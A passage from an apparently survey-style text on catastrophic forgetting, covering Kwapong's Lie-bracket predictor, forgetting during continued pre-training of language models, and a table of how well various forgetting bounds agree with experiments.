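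The advantage was smaller over sequences of five tasks. With separate outputs, the bracket beat EWC on MNIST and the CIFAR-10 features and roughly tied with it on Fashion-MNIST. But on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bracket did worse than a quadratic estimate of A's loss that used the same summary and included the leftover gradient. The bracket also became less reliable on those two datasets as the summaries aged.

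Kwapong also found that forgetting of A almost exactly matched the difference in A's loss between the two training orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. This match is nearly guaranteed, because a network that learns A last ends near a minimum of A's loss. The early predictions are stronger evidence, but they only rank runs and do not estimate how much a network will forget.

The method doesn't require keeping old data, but it still needs storage. Its summary takes 22 numbers per weight, or about 24 megabytes for the MNIST network at 32-bit precision, while the training images for one task take up about 9 megabytes. The method is therefore mainly useful when privacy rules or data agreements forbid keeping the images.

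### Forgetting in language models

The experiments above used image classifiers or small synthetic networks, so they do not show how close any of these bounds is to the actual forgetting in a large language model.

Some results on language models agree with the direction of the theory's predictions. Korte and colleagues report that when Ibrahim and colleagues continued pre-training language models in 2024, moving from the Pile, a mostly English collection, to German web text required more replay than moving to another mostly English collection. Their methods matched full retraining when the new text arrived as a mixture of domains, but did poorly when the same text arrived one domain at a time. This resembles the advantage of random orders over blocked ones, though the experiments did not test any predicted rate. Forgetting remains a practical problem. In 2026, Rei and colleagues found that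 continued multilingual pre-training still lowered performance on general benchmarks, so the models needed further alignment training.

Testing the bounds themselves would be difficult. The same opening words can continue differently in different documents, so no parameters can predict every next word with certainty, and the loss cannot reach zero. Large-scale pre-training also usually stops far from convergence on any one source. Fine-tuning on a small dataset for many passes comes closer to the theory's assumptions.

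Developers rarely publish the original training data, which makes it hard to measure the loss on old tasks or find a joint solution. Korte and colleagues add that moving from pre-training to alignment changes the training objective as well as the data, so forgetting measured between those stages has at least two possible causes. Researchers can still try to predict forgetting without a bound. Kwapong cites 2024 work by Jin and Ren that forecasts which examples a language model will forget after an update, using stored outputs or internal representations of the old examples.

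### Agreement by type of bound

The table also includes results that researchers tested alongside their own theory, such as Karpel and colleagues' scaling rule for regularisation. The Lie bracket is a predictor, not a bound.

| Bound or estimate | Where tested | Agreement in direction | Agreement in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/k$ bounds for random orders | Image classifiers with randomly recurring classes | Yes, over hundreds of tasks | Not tested; distance to a joint solution unknown |
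| Bounds for cyclic orders | Repeated sequence of MNIST digit pairs | Yes | Not tested |
| Two-task similarity formulas | Image classifiers on one pass | Mixed; some show a peak at intermediate similarity | Not tested |
| Width and depth bound (Guha and Lakshman) | Feed-forward networks up to width 65,536 | Yes for width, roughly for depth | Poor where computed; greatly exaggerates depth |
| Curvature estimate (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | Rotated and Permuted MNIST | Yes, strong correlation | Not established |
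| Lie bracket (Kwapong) | Small networks on three image datasets | Yes for slow forgetting of well-learned tasks | None claimed; ranks runs only |
| Best penalty grows as $T/\ln T$ (Karpel and colleagues) | MNIST with noisy labels | Yes | No; growth matches but values differ |
| Single-pass convex bounds (Cao and colleagues) | Small networks on Permuted MNIST and CIFAR-100 | Yes for data amount and similarity; inconclusive for order | Not tested |
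| Stability bounds (Zheng and colleagues) | AlexNet and a residual network | Mostly | Not tested; constants unknown |
| Wide-network bound (Taheri and colleagues) | Synthetic XOR data, MNIST and small transformers | Mostly | Poor; far above measured forgetting |
| Loss-based information bounds (Wen and colleagues) | MNIST and CIFAR-10 with replay | Yes for the generalisation gap | Informative for the gap; forgetting not measured |
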